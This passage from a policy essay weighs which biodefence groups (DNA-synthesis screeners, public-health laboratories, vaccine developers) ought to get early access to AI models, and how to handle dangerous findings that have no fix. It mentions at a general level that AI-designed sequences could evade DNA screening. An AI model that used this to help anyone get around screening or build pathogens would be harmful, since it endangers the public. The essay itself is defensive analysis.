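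Biological defence is also useful when there is no attacker. An Ebola vaccine saves lives in a natural outbreak, whereas fixing a software flaw protects no one if nobody would have exploited it. Early access can therefore be worthwhile in biology even if it gives defenders no lead over attackers.

### Which defenders should come first

DNA-synthesis screeners have the best case for early access. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences, but an attacker might use AI to design a sequence that does the same harm without resembling any of them. Fourth Eon therefore tries to screen orders by working out what the DNA would do. DNA companies can install an improved screen as a software update, without a clinical trial, and it can work before anyone knows which pathogen an attacker will choose.

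Attackers can choose a supplier that doesn't screen orders, so screening by 19 of 20 companies gives much less than 95% protection. Unlike in the exposure model above, where each installed fix reduced the danger a little, most of the benefit here may come from persuading the last few companies to screen. A legal requirement could do more to achieve that than a better AI model. Screening also doesn't stop an attacker who already has a sample of the pathogen.

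Public-health laboratories can also prepare for unknown threats. OpenAI's biodefence plan includes support for metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, so a laboratory doesn't have to know what it is looking for. Laboratories can design a test for a specific pathogen only after identifying it. Earlier detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every five days, finding an outbreak 15 days (three doublings) sooner means finding it at one eighth of the size. But laboratories still need samples, sequencing machines and staff to investigate alarms, and many have the same staffing problems as small hospitals.

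Vaccine developers could prevent the most illness, but they need the riskiest kinds of help, including help with growing live pathogens. They can start work on known viruses now. When a new virus is identified, they need dependable access that day, which matters more than having the model a few months before everyone else. AI developers could approve vaccine developers in advance and test the safeguards on realistic vaccine work, so that a filter doesn't block that work in an emergency. An abrupt shutdown like the one in June 2026 would be especially harmful during an outbreak.

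| Candidate | Before the pathogen is known | After it is known | What an attacker could learn from a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-synthesis screeners | Can improve screening for many threats | Can add the new sequence quickly | Which orders would pass |
| Public-health laboratories | Can build general detection | Can design and distribute a test | What they fail to detect |
| Vaccine developers | Can work on known viruses and general methods | Need months or longer for trials and production | How to grow a pathogen or get around a vaccine |

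OpenAI's plan also covers respirators, cleaner indoor air and other non-medical measures, which can reduce the spread of an unidentified airborne disease. Engineers can probably do most of this work with public models, since it requires little knowledge of dangerous biology. Funding for equipment is likely to help them more than early access.

### Findings without a patch

Coordinated disclosure depends on a fix being ready soon, which is often not possible in biology. Suppose an AI model predicts that a particular change to a virus would defeat an existing vaccine. The finding could help a developer design a better vaccine, but it could also help an attacker choose what to build. It would remain dangerous until the new vaccine had reached most people, which might take years.

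In the exposure model, *u* is close to zero when almost nobody has the new protection yet, and publishing then helps only if *b* is smaller than *a*. This means that attackers who read the finding would have to be less likely to use it than they were to discover it unaided, which will seldom be true of a finding that specifies exactly what to make. It would be safer to tell a few vaccine developers which part of the virus to target, without revealing the change that prompted the advice.

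Coordinated disclosure works better for gaps in DNA screening. A researcher who finds a dangerous design that passes the screen can warn the screening firms, wait for them to update their software, and then publish a general description. The design itself should stay secret even after the update, because a supplier that doesn't screen would still make the DNA.

OpenAI will have to decide how much its partners should publish. On the application page for its *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, OpenAI encourages teams to "share findings early" and gives priority to projects with a clear plan for distributing their work. In its June plan, it promised to publish its own findings only where that would not create information hazards (knowledge that could help someone cause harm). A study of indoor air filters can easily satisfy both policies, but a screening company that published every dangerous order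 its software had missed would satisfy only the first. The application includes questions about responsible use and biosecurity, so OpenAI and each team could agree before the work begins on what to withhold.
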